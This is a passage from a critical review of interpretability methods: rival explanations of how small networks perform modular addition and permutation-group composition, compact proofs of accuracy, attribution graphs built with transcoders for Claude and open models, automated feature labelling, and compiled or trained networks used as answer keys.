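Spread here means standard deviation. A value near 0 means the difference between the inputs accounts for most of the variation. The value was 0.17 for the network with fixed attention, as expected for the pizza algorithm, and 0.85 for the standard network.

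The high value is harder to interpret. An exact clock would give the right answer the same score for every pair, leaving no variation to measure. When the team kept only one circle at a time, the standard network's scores varied with the sum a + b, which the clock explanation doesn't predict. They suspect the last step of the algorithm is imperfect, which may be right but is a guess made to fit the result.

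The evidence for the pizza algorithm is stronger. If a network uses it, keeping only one circle should make the network fail on pairs that are nearly opposite on that circle. The network with fixed attention failed completely at particular differences between the two inputs, and its overall accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles, accuracy recovered to 91.4%, because pairs that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. The standard network's accuracy didn't depend on the difference.

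When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the pizza network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the network's scores. The clock formula still explained about 75%, although the network wasn't using it. A researcher who didn't know the pizza formula could have reported the 75% as a fairly good fit and attributed the remaining variance to noise.

The outcome favoured Nanda and colleagues, since the standard network resembled theirs and seemed to use their algorithm. But nobody can infer the algorithm from the task alone, because small changes to a network's width or attention could switch it from one algorithm to the other, and some networks used neither. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024), a separate study of modular addition, also found the pizza algorithm. Barez and colleagues summarise the learned algorithm as trigonometric identities that implement modular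 addition, which is broad enough to describe both algorithms.

### Two accounts of the same shuffles

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, extended the angle-addition idea to a harder task. There are 120 ways to shuffle five cards, and together with the rule for combining them, these shuffles form the permutation group S₅. The network receives two shuffles and must name the single shuffle equivalent to doing both in order.

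Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network uses a representation, which assigns each shuffle a matrix so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined shuffle. The network multiplies the matrices for its two inputs, a and b. To score each possible answer c, it multiplies the result by the matrix for the reverse of c and takes the trace, which is the sum of the diagonal entries. If c is right, the matrices cancel to the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), so the clock is a special case of this algorithm.

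In the network the team studied most closely, two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the scores. The weights that encode the inputs used 17 of the 120 available dimensions, exactly the number these two representations need. Ablating the product of the two matrices for the larger representation raised the loss from 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing. Ablating what the team regarded as noise did no harm. The team found broadly similar results in seven groups and two kinds of network, although networks learned different representations in different training runs.

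Chughtai and colleagues showed that the product of large matrices was present in the activations, but they hadn't worked out how the neurons computed it and treated that step as a black box. Their evidence still seemed sufficient because it covered the inputs, the neurons and the outputs, and the ablations had the predicted effects.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same kind of network on shuffles of five and six cards and "came to completely different conclusions". They noticed that the two numbers a neuron adds together, one for each shuffle, took only a few distinct values. One of their examples amounts to this:

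| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first shuffle moves the card in position 5 to this position | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| The second shuffle moves the card in this position to position 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

The neuron takes one number from each row. They cancel only if both come from the same column, which means the two shuffles together move the card from position 5 to position 1. Otherwise, this neuron or a partner with opposite signs is active and raises the scores of answers that don't make that move. There are 25 such moves, and knowing which ones the combined shuffle makes is enough to identify it.

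Stander and colleagues proposed that the network sorts shuffles into sets, called cosets, and rules out answers, rather than multiplying matrices. Almost every neuron had the pattern of values they predicted. They also used interventions to test the circuit's properties, and concluded that they had completely reverse-engineered the network.

A simpler part of the same networks shows how both accounts could fit. Every shuffle consists of either an even or an odd number of swaps. Let s be 1 for an even shuffle and −1 for an odd one, so that the combined shuffle of x and y has the value s(x)s(y). Two neurons can calculate this:

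s(x)s(y) = 1 − max(0, s(x) − s(y)) − max(0, s(y) − s(x))

If the shuffles match, both neurons are 0 and the result is 1. If they differ, one neuron is 2 and the result is −1. Chughtai and colleagues could describe this as multiplying 1×1 matrices, and Stander and colleagues as sorting shuffles into two cosets. Both descriptions would be correct, and no experiment on these neurons could distinguish between them.

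### Why both accounts were incomplete

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that most of the larger circuits also fit both descriptions, for a reason neither team had given. The reason is easiest to picture with four cards. Each of the 24 ways to shuffle them corresponds to a rotation or reflection of a tetrahedron that rearranges its four corners. With five cards, the equivalent shape has five corners in four dimensions.

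Each neuron's input is the position of one corner along a fixed direction after a shuffle. A matrix moves the corner, so the input is a weighted sum of the matrix's entries, as Chughtai and colleagues had observed. The corner can only land on another corner, so the input takes only a few values, as Stander and colleagues had observed. Wu and colleagues proved that the two observations together are equivalent to this description.

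Neither earlier account explained how the neurons work together. Many sets of numbers would cancel in the way that Stander and colleagues described, and some of them would produce a bad network. Their account also didn't mention the constants that the network adds to the scores. Wu and colleagues found that a complete circuit has neurons for every pair of corners, b and b′, which all measure along the same direction, v. Together they give a possible answer z the score

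score(z) = −Σ bᵀ ρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹) b′ × max(0, vᵀ(b − b′))

Here ρ gives the matrix for a shuffle, x and y are the inputs, z is a possible answer, and x⁻¹ and y⁻¹ are the shuffles that undo x and y. The score depends on x, y and z only through the combination x⁻¹zy⁻¹, which leaves the order unchanged when z is correct. The scores for one pair of inputs are therefore a rearrangement of the scores for any other pair.

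The new account also explains why networks learned one representation much more often than another with matrices of the same size, which had surprised Chughtai and colleagues. The smallest shape for the common representation has five corners and the smallest for the rarer one has ten, so a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons for the first and at least 100 for the second. Sorting all the representations by the size of their smallest shape puts them in order of how often networks learned them, but sorting by matrix size does not. This is good evidence for the account because the data were not collected in order to support it.

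Wu and colleagues then applied the interventions that Stander and colleagues had relied on to a network for which the coset explanation couldn't be true, and the results went in the same direction. This test resembles the null controls in the previous section, except that the network had learned the task and lacked only the proposed mechanism. The success of the original interventions was therefore only weak support for the coset explanation, although their failure could have counted strongly against it.

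Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) use this dispute in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* to argue for a platform where researchers can keep reviewing published work and sharing replications. They describe the two accounts as partially correct but incomparable because their methods differ. That seems too pessimistic, since Wu and colleagues did compare them and found exactly how they were related. Replication might not have helped much, because both teams' observations about individual neurons were right and repeating the measurements would have confirmed both. The useful experiment was to run one team's tests on a network where its explanation was known to be false.

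### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

Wu and colleagues also compared the explanations by using them to prove that the networks give the right answers. The method came from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024).

Running a network on every possible input proves exactly how accurate it is, but this takes a long time and requires no understanding of how the network works. A correct explanation should allow a shorter proof. For instance, if the order of the inputs doesn't matter, the proof doesn't have to check every order. Gross and colleagues therefore judge an explanation by how much accuracy it can guarantee and how much calculation the guarantee takes.

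Researchers trained 151 transformers, each with a single attention head, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The models' average accuracy was 99.92%. The explanation for how they do this is that the head attends far more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4.

The researchers wrote 102 kinds of proof, which used this explanation to different degrees. These are the averages for four of them:

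| Proof | Calculations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 17 million inputs | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Split the network into separate paths and ignore the order of the numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use how attention grows with the size of a number | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without an algebraic refinement | 2 million | 34.9% |

Even a limited understanding saved a lot of work, since the second proof guarantees 95.3% accuracy with about four million times fewer calculations than the first. The next proof reduced the calculations by much less, and its guaranteed accuracy was 25 percentage points lower. The networks were still right 99.9% of the time, but the simplified description left out small details, and the proof had to allow for those details reducing accuracy as much as possible.

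In ordinary ablation, researchers choose the values that replace the unexplained parts of a network, but in a proof they have to assume the worst values they can't rule out. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation. Suppose an explanation of the network with two copying units, whose output is A OR B, mentions only A. When the input X is 0, A is 0, but the explanation doesn't rule out B being 1, which would make the output wrong. The proof can guarantee the right answer only when X is 1, so the bound on accuracy is 50%, even though the circuit containing only A is perfectly faithful.

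If better explanations give better guarantees, the same proof should give tighter guarantees for networks that fit its assumptions more closely. Gross and colleagues found some evidence of this. One type of proof assumes that attention depends on a single quantity, roughly the size of the number. Its guarantees were tighter for networks that fit this assumption more closely, and in the clearest case the closeness of the fit explained 41% of the variation in tightness between networks.

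### Using proofs to compare rivals

For the shuffling task, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that takes a network and an explanation and returns an accuracy that the network is certain to reach:

1. It builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. For each pair of inputs, it calculates how far the right answer leads in the idealised network.
3. It calculates an upper limit on how much the real network's errors could reduce that lead.
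4. It counts the pair as proven if the lead is larger than this limit.

If the right answer leads by 5 and the errors can reduce that lead by at most 3, the real network must be right. If the errors could reduce it by 6, the pair doesn't count, even if the network gets it right. The guarantee is the share of pairs that count.

Researchers trained 100 networks on shuffles of five cards. Running every input through a network took 2.20 seconds, while the proof based on corners took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks. The proof based on cosets did not guarantee accuracy above 0% for any network.

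The proof based on corners also guaranteed nothing for about half of the networks. The team found that many of these departed from the explanation in specific ways, such as having neurons that measured along different directions when they should have shared one, or having no neuron for some pairs of corners. The average guarantee was 50.4% for all the networks and 91.7% for the 55 without these faults. The second figure is somewhat inflated because the team identified the faults by looking at networks where the proof had failed. Checking new networks for the same faults before running the proofs would avoid this.

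All 100 networks had the properties that the two earlier teams had reported, so tests based on those properties would have passed every network, including the ones that Wu and colleagues admit they don't understand. The failed proofs showed them which networks needed a closer look.

### What a guarantee leaves open

A proof removes several sources of circularity. It covers every input in the task, so a researcher can't choose prompts that suit her explanation. In the toy network for "Nobel Peace Prize", a proof that covered "Greater Peace" would have to account for the difference between detecting "Nobel" and detecting capital letters. She also can't mislead herself by trying many explanations and keeping the best, because the proof's guarantee, unlike a high interchange intervention accuracy, is true however she found the explanation. A false explanation can only make the guarantee weaker.

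But the guarantee is about the network's answers. A proof that runs the network on every input gives the best possible bound without explaining how the network works, so a high bound supports an explanation only if the proof also takes less computation than that. Even then, the proof depends on the mathematical structure that the explanation describes, not on its wording. Renaming the corners or describing the circuit in terms of matrices and cosets would leave the calculation unchanged. That does little harm when the descriptions are equivalent, as they partly were in the shuffling dispute. But enumerating the explanations of small networks turned up some that contradict each other, and two different shortcuts could lead to similar guarantees.

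A weak guarantee is also ambiguous, because it can come from a poor explanation or a loose proof. In the task of finding the largest number, one algebraic refinement raised the bound from 34.9% to 70.2%, although neither the networks nor the basic explanation had changed. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that turning an informal explanation into a proof is an informal step, and that their coset proof may have been more pessimistic than necessary. They preferred the corners explanation, yet wrote the proofs for both. The comparison would be fairer if the defenders of each explanation wrote their own proof.

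Researchers also have to define what a network is supposed to do before they can prove that it does it. Nobody disputes the right answer for shuffles, but defining the task for a language model that completes "Mary and John went to the store" requires the same assumption about what the whole model does that earlier circuit studies made. Proving high accuracy also does little to explain why a network makes its mistakes, and in GPT-2 small, explaining the mistakes turned out to be a harder test of the circuit.

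### Proofs for larger networks

The main obstacle to longer proofs is that small errors add up. Suppose the right answer leads by 5, and four unexplained parts can each reduce the lead by at most 2, but no two of them do so on the same input. The true lead never falls below 3. A researcher who doesn't know that the errors occur on different inputs has to subtract all four, which gives a lower bound of −3 and doesn't guarantee that the right answer wins.

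Gross and colleagues had this problem with a single attention head, whose attention depends on the product of four matrices. A simple approximation to the product had a small error. But when they approximated each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, the possible error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the guarantee was trivial. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up across layers. If so, a deep network could have no short proof even if its mechanism is simple and well understood.

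*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) favours compact proofs as a way to evaluate any causal explanation of a network's mechanism, because they directly reward accuracy and simplicity. This is reasonable in principle, but the successes with shuffles and largest numbers came from single-layer networks, where researchers could also run every input and check the answer. Wu and colleagues mention similar progress on modular addition, where Chun Hei Yip and colleagues (2024) found that the neurons jointly approximate an integral and used this to bound a network's error in linear time.

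For larger networks, Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens. In the example with four unexplained parts, such an estimate might assume that the errors are unrelated and so rarely occur together. This could make the method practical, but unlike a worst-case guarantee, the estimate could fail if the explanation is wrong. Researchers would have to justify treating the unexplained parts as unrelated noise, since the object's influence in GPT-2 small came from parts that the original explanation had left out.

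## Substitute models: feature labels and attribution graphs

Since 2025, many researchers have studied large language models through a substitute. They train a second network to imitate part of the model using features that are easier to label, work out how the substitute reaches an answer, and then test that account on the original. Two papers that Anthropic published in March 2025 established this method. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains it, mostly with a small 18-layer research model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024. Two months later, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that applies the method to openly available models. The website Neuronpedia hosts replications by researchers from five organisations, including Google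 DeepMind.

Using a substitute model can introduce circular reasoning in another way, because the interpreter has to read the substitute correctly and the substitute has to work the same way as the model it imitates.

### Building the substitute

An SAE rewrites a layer's activations, whereas a transcoder predicts an MLP block's output from its input and can therefore take the block's place. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

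a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = Σ D_{k→ℓ} a_k, for k from 1 to ℓ

Here x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a_ℓ lists the feature activations, and ŷ_ℓ is the estimate of the MLP block's output. E and D are the transcoder's learned weights, and JumpReLU sets a feature's activation to zero unless it exceeds a threshold. Training minimizes the sum of the squared difference between the estimate and the real output and a penalty on active features. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active on each word or piece of a word.

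The team first replaced all the MLP blocks in the 18-layer model with the transcoder. This was a real test of the substitute, and its most likely next word matched the original's on only 50% of test prompts. The prompts were fairly hard, since the team used only words that the model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.

To study a particular prompt, researchers build a more exact version of the substitute model, called a local replacement model. They fix the attention patterns at their values in the original model and add an error term wherever the transcoder's estimate is wrong. The outputs then match the original model's exactly, but *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that this is only because the error terms make up for whatever the transcoder misses. If an MLP block outputs 10 and the transcoder estimates 7, the error term is 3. If the transcoder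 estimates 0, the error term is 10 and the outputs still match, so the match isn't evidence that the features are right.

Fixing these quantities also makes the direct effects between features easy to calculate. The effect of feature s on feature t is

A_{s→t} = a_s w_{s→t}

where a_s is the activation of s and w_{s→t} is the weight between them on this prompt. An attribution graph is a diagram of these effects. It starts from the words in the prompt and the error terms, and leads through the active features to the possible outputs.

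### One graph from input to output

One of the prompts was "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completed with "DAG". The group is fictional, so the model had to construct the acronym rather than retrieve a memorized one. But the prompt already suggests what to look for, because anyone who knows how acronyms work will expect the model to take the first letter of each word.

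A program then traces the influences on "DAG" backwards. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the program keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output and prunes the rest. Ameisen and colleagues call their thresholds arbitrary and say they chose them by hand to preserve important paths while keeping the graph readable. For a similar acronym, the 80% threshold left 55 nodes and a 95% threshold left 236. A researcher's idea of which paths are important can therefore affect which ones she sees.

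Next, the researchers label the remaining features by looking at the texts that activate them and the words they promote. For abstract features in the middle layers, the researchers may also look at connections to other features. This is the same circular reasoning as in *Zoom In*. A feature that connects "Digital" to "say DAG" is easy to label "say D", and the label then makes those same connections look sensible.

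The expected answer has the most influence when researchers group features. One team merged three features that responded to "digital" in different capitalizations and contexts, because on this prompt it mattered only that the word starts with D. They could decide this only by assuming that the model was building an acronym. They describe the grouping as somewhat subjective, and none of the automatic methods they tried produced all the groups they needed. In another of their graphs, the group labelled "Michael Jordan" includes a feature that responds more strongly to "synergy" than to Jordan.

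The finished graph has three main paths. Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each promote features for saying the word's first letter in the right position, and these promote "DAG". "National" has little influence in the graph. The team suspects this is because it mainly affects attention, which the method doesn't explain.

Published diagrams show only selected parts of a graph and leave out necessary but "boring" features. For this reason, Ameisen and colleagues deliberately don't measure how well the selected parts account for the output. The scores they report for whole graphs therefore don't apply to the explanations people read. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes a similar gap in an earlier method that built circuits from SAE features, where the circuits researchers interpreted had a faithfulness of only 0.21.

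### What steering can contradict

Researchers test a graph by steering, which means changing features in the original model. In the acronym example, the team reversed the sign of each group's activations. Reversing either "Digital" or "Analytics" reduced the activation of "say DA_", as the graph predicted.

Some of this agreement was guaranteed. Suppose feature A has an activation of 2 and a weight of 3 to feature B. Changing A's activation to −2 lowers B's input by 12, because the experiment repeats the multiplication that produced the connection in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues accept that, with attention fixed, steering is "nearly forced" to confirm direct effects. If the graph shows that A promotes B, B promotes C and C promotes a word, then steering A really tests the graph only through its effects on C and the word.

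The researchers also chose which range of layers to steer, picking the one that had the largest effect on the output. Reversing "say _A" had little effect on the output, but multiplying it by −5 changed it. They point out that this group has only one feature while "say D_" has six, which is a reasonable explanation for the weak effect. Still, as with trying several labels, searching over layers and strengths weakens the evidence.

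In their study of Claude, Lindsey and colleagues fixed their feature labels and groups before measuring the effects of steering, so they couldn't adjust them to fit the results. They also regard changes in the model's actual answers as the most important evidence. Claude completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The attribution graph suggests Claude first works out that the state is Texas, although it also shows a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin". When the team replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the intermediate step, because the labels implied that particular answer and swapping the wrong features would be unlikely to produce it.

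Other results are easier to overinterpret. When Claude adds 36 and 59, suppressing the features for a final 6 changes its answer from 95 to 98, and suppressing the features for a final 9 changes it to 91. The first result alone would suggest that Claude now adds 9 to 9 to get the last digit, but the second doesn't fit this pattern, because adding 6 to 6 would give 92. Ameisen and colleagues report both results and warn against such numerology. Someone who had run only the first experiment could have presented it as precise confirmation of the pattern.

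The team also compared the graphs with the original model more systematically, by ablating every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts. The predicted influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. In a separate test, they made the same changes to the substitute and the original. The effects were similar in direction one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable for short connections than for long chains. Steering can really test only the long chains, because its results on short connections can hardly disagree with the graph.

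### What the graphs leave out

Two scores measure how much of a graph comes from error terms. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt entirely through features. The completeness score gives partial credit by averaging the share of each important node's input that doesn't come from error terms. Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from one feature, which gets 80% of its input from the prompt, and the rest is error in both cases. Completeness is 0.8, but the replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

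*Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports a completeness score of 0.902 and a replacement score of 0.617 for a new transcoder, the best of the four designs it compared on 100 prompts. More than a third of the influence on the output therefore came from error terms, which nobody can interpret. Averages can also hide complete failures. In a request for malware disguised with odd spelling and capital letters, almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error terms, so the graph couldn't show why the model refused.

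Attribution graphs also hold attention patterns fixed, so they don't show why the model attended where it did. Ameisen and colleagues asked a model in what year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. In the graph, the answer "B" came mainly from a feature that marks the correct option, but nothing showed how the model had identified 1945 as correct. They say the graphs are essentially useless in many such cases.

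Even a graph with few errors can look simpler than the model. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer showed Copenhagen and Denmark features repeatedly reinforcing each other. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed a chain of seven steps into features in the first layer, so its graph did not show the reinforcement. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their substitute is unfaithful if the original model contains this process.

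Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe their published examples as a biased sample of successes. This is unusually candid, but the estimate is hard to interpret because a graph that matches a researcher's expectations will probably satisfy her sooner. It would help to know how many graphs seemed satisfying and then failed when the team steered the model.

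### A rhyme that seemed to be planned

The best reply to this worry is a case where the researchers expected the opposite of what they found. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude to continue a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Since language models produce one word at a time, the team expected Claude to find a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

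Instead, the graph showed features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the second line had begun. Suppressing the "rabbit" features made Claude write a different line ending in "habit". The same features also promoted the word "like" in the middle of the line, so they seemed to influence the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. Steering worked only at the line break. The team injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and Claude ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases.

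As with the high-low frequency detectors, the result surprised the researchers, which makes simple confirmation bias less likely. If their choices had steered the result, it should have favoured improvisation.

But a surprise doesn't rule out errors unrelated to the team's expectations, such as a misleading feature created by the transcoder. After seeing the graph, the team also came to expect planning, and they designed the later experiments to investigate it.

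Some of the experiments deal with these problems better than others. Injecting a feature shows that it can control the ending, but not that Claude normally uses it that way. Some of the new endings didn't rhyme, as when Claude followed "The silver moon casts its gentle light" with a line ending in "green". In another poem, injecting "rabbit" produced "a timid hare", so the feature may represent the animal as well as the word. Suppressing features that were already active is better evidence of what Claude normally does.

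The team found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They suggest that the transcoder may have missed the features in the other poems, or that Claude may not always plan. But if researchers always chose the first explanation, no poem could be evidence against planning.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) later made the claim more precise. Under its definition, a model plans only if an internal representation of a future word causes it to produce both that word and a suitable context for the word. Finding the future word in the activations isn't enough, because a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 is easy to predict but has no need to plan.

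One study tested five openly available Qwen-3 models on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the right article is "an" because the expected next word is "accountant". A program selected features that promoted the expected word or were active on texts containing it. This removes some human judgement, but the search still starts from the expected answer. Ablating the features made the models worse at choosing "an", while strengthening them often corrected mistakes. Strengthening random features didn't help. The effects almost disappeared when the right article was "a", which is more common and which a model can guess without planning the word that follows.

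After the result with Claude, Hanna and Ameisen also looked for longer-range planning in couplets. The Qwen models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even the large ones didn't use it to shape the line. This shows that researchers who look for planning in attribution graphs don't always find it. It doesn't contradict the result for Claude, which is a different model with a different transcoder.

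*What's the plan?* (2026) steered other open models without relying on attribution graphs. Steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model, but steering at the line break changed it in only some. Unlike the Qwen study, the paper found evidence of planning in the choice between "a" and "an" in all 23 models. The two studies used different interventions, so they may disagree partly about how strongly an intervention has to influence the choice of article before the effect counts as planning.

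### Labels written and scored by language models

Nobody can label 30 million features by hand, so researchers often have language models write and score the labels, as Heap and colleagues did for random networks. Three scoring methods are common. In simulation, a model uses the label to predict an activation for every word, and the score is the correlation with the real activations. In detection, the model judges whether a text contains anything that matches the label. In fuzzing, it judges whether the words marked in a text match the label. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatic labels but generally found human ones more reliable.

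Researchers have also begun to automate later steps. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to group and name the features in a graph. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the graphs to a model that also processes images, but still relies on human experts to derive the final circuit. Automation makes the judgements easier to repeat, including any mistaken ones.

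The way a pipeline prepares its test texts can reveal the answer, even if it avoids simple double dipping by scoring a label on texts that the labelling model hasn't seen. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined stored fuzzing tests for 500 random SAE features in GPT-2 small. The pipeline had cut most of the positive examples so that the feature's strongest activation was on the ninth of 17 tokens. A rule that answered yes whenever the ninth token was marked, without reading the label or the text, scored 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the labels.

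These figures are balanced accuracies:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of positives accepted + share of negatives rejected)

Always answering yes would therefore score 0.5. The stored tests didn't record which words the pipeline had marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks from its code. Placing the marks on the negative examples at random instead lowered the rule's score to 0.880, and its advantage was no longer clear. But another rule, which only counted the marks regardless of position, scored 0.969.

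So a high score on these tests doesn't show that a label is informative. It also doesn't show that the language models exploited the ninth position, since they rarely followed it in the few examples where it pointed to the wrong answer. Chen then built a fairer simulation test from ordinary text cut at random points. One scoring model reached an average correlation of 0.331 using the real labels and 0.013 after Chen shuffled the labels between features, so the labels did contain useful information. Shuffling labels is an easy control for anyone using automatic scores to adopt.

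However, a shuffled label usually describes something quite different, so a label can beat it without being precise. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, recommends testing labels on unseen contrasting examples that distinguish a feature from its neighbours. For instance, the label "legal language" might predict a feature's activations well but fit many other features equally well. Comparing the feature's activations on a text about contracts and one about criminal trials could show whether a narrower label is better.

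### Labels that fail when someone intervenes

Chen cites earlier research in which a label could score highly in simulation and still miss a neuron's causal role. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) makes a similar point about scores that rank features by how strongly their activations are associated with a behaviour. Researchers can use these scores to choose which features to test, but not to predict how much editing a feature will change the output.

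*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in a toy model whose true features were known. An SAE has one set of weights that detects features and another that writes them back into the activations. In some cases, a latent's writing direction matched a true feature, but the latent didn't activate when that feature was present, so ablating the latent would do nothing. A standard similarity measure also ignores sign, so a direction can count as a match even if steering along it does the opposite of what its label implies.

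Intervening on a feature can change the output as expected by activating a dormant pathway, one the model does not normally use. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* therefore recommends checking the natural pathway even when the feature's label predicts its activations and the intervention succeeds.

A newer method replaces the dictionary of features with ordinary sentences. One copy of the model describes an activation in words, and another copy tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects to treating these descriptions as explanations. The objection seems right, because a description can contain enough information to reconstruct an activation without showing which parts of that information the model uses.

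Researchers can label a feature much better when they can check the label thoroughly, as they can with arithmetic. Based on examples of text, Ameisen and colleagues thought that one feature in Claude represented sums ending in 5. They then recorded its activity on all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99. The feature responded only when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9. The original label described the word that usually came next rather than the feature's input.

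The corrected label also held up in an unexpected setting. Lindsey and colleagues found the feature active in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so Claude could work out the publication year by adding 36 to 59. When they replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, Claude changed the year from 1995 to 1998, as the label predicted. Labels for addition are easier to check because every pair of numbers has an agreed answer. Ameisen and colleagues expect their labels to be worse for subjects such as refusals, where a model may have dozens of similar features and nobody has a complete list of cases to check them against.

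## Known answers: built-in mechanisms, blind audits and practical use

Outside arithmetic, researchers rarely have agreed answers to check their labels against. The surest way to get an answer without relying on interpretation is to build the mechanism into the network.

### Compiling a program into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a language with two main types of instruction. One changes the value at each position separately, as an MLP block does, and the other gathers values from other positions, as an attention head does.

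Their main example reports what share of the characters so far are the letter x. For the input "xacx", it computes these values:

| Character | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it an x? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Share of x so far | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Tracr compiles a program in six steps:

1. It draws the program as a graph, with a node for each operation.
2. It works out which values each node could take.
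3. It translates each node separately into an MLP block or an attention head, using a library of hand-designed parts.
4. It assigns the parts to layers, so that each part comes after the ones it depends on.
5. It gives every variable its own dimensions in the residual stream, which no other variable uses.
6. It fills in the weight matrices.

In the finished network, an MLP block computes the second row of the table and an attention head in the next layer computes the third. If a researcher concludes that the MLP block detects x, anyone can confirm it by checking the program.

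The drawback is that these networks look very little like trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and no two features share a dimension. Lindner and colleagues tried to make them more realistic by training a matrix that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions, while keeping the other weights fixed. The letter-counting network worked about as well with 6 dimensions as with its original 14.

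A network that sorts numbers also kept almost perfect accuracy after compression, but its layers' outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the originals. The compressed network seemed to encode each number's target position as a single quantity, instead of using a separate dimension for each position. The mechanism changed even though the training had penalised differences in the layers' outputs. The original program was therefore no longer an exact answer key, and nobody could have told this from the network's answers.

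### Training a network to follow a circuit

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained 86 small transformers from scratch, forcing each to follow a known circuit. They based 85 of them on Tracr programs and one on a simplified version of the indirect object circuit.

They started from an existing method, interchange intervention training, which turns interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) into a training target. The researcher assigns each step of the program to a part of the network, then penalises the network when a swap doesn't have the effect the program predicts.

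This method never tests the parts that have no assigned step. Suppose the program computes 3x + 2 and the network has three units:

h₁ = 3x + 2, h₂ = x, h₃ = −x

output = h₁ + h₂ + h₃

Only h₁ has an assigned step. The output is always correct because h₂ and h₃ cancel. Swapping h₁ between inputs also always has the predicted effect. But if h₂ comes from a run on x = 4 while the rest of the network runs on x = 1, the output is 8 instead of 5. So the network does something the supposed circuit leaves out. Gupta and colleagues' strict version of the training also swaps the unassigned parts and penalises any change in the output. They trained their main networks until both kinds of swap gave the right result every time on the validation data.

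They then ran five automatic discovery methods on 16 of the networks and scored how well each one ranked the circuit's real connections above the others. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, clearly did better than subnetwork probing, which uses gradients to learn which components to keep. If we picked one score at random from each of the two, ACDC's would be higher about 74% of the time. An earlier comparison, which relied mostly on circuits that people had found by hand, hadn't found a clear difference between them. A hand-found circuit is itself an interpretation, so when a method disagrees with it, either one could be wrong, which is another case of the experimenter's regress.

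A simple version of attribution patching, which estimates the effects of interventions from gradients, did badly. A more careful version was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC. Gupta and colleagues conclude that it is as good as ACDC, but with 16 networks, failing to find a difference is weak evidence that none exists.

The answer key also depends on the choice of intervention. When Gupta and colleagues set activations to zero instead of swapping them between inputs, parts outside the circuits affected the output. Strict training allows this because an unassigned part can still supply a constant, like unit D in the toy network for "Nobel Peace Prize". They say that the circuits may not be entirely true, but also that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable. The answer key defines the true circuit by swaps between inputs, which may favour methods that test components similarly,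 such as ACDC.

### Do built-in circuits resemble learned ones?

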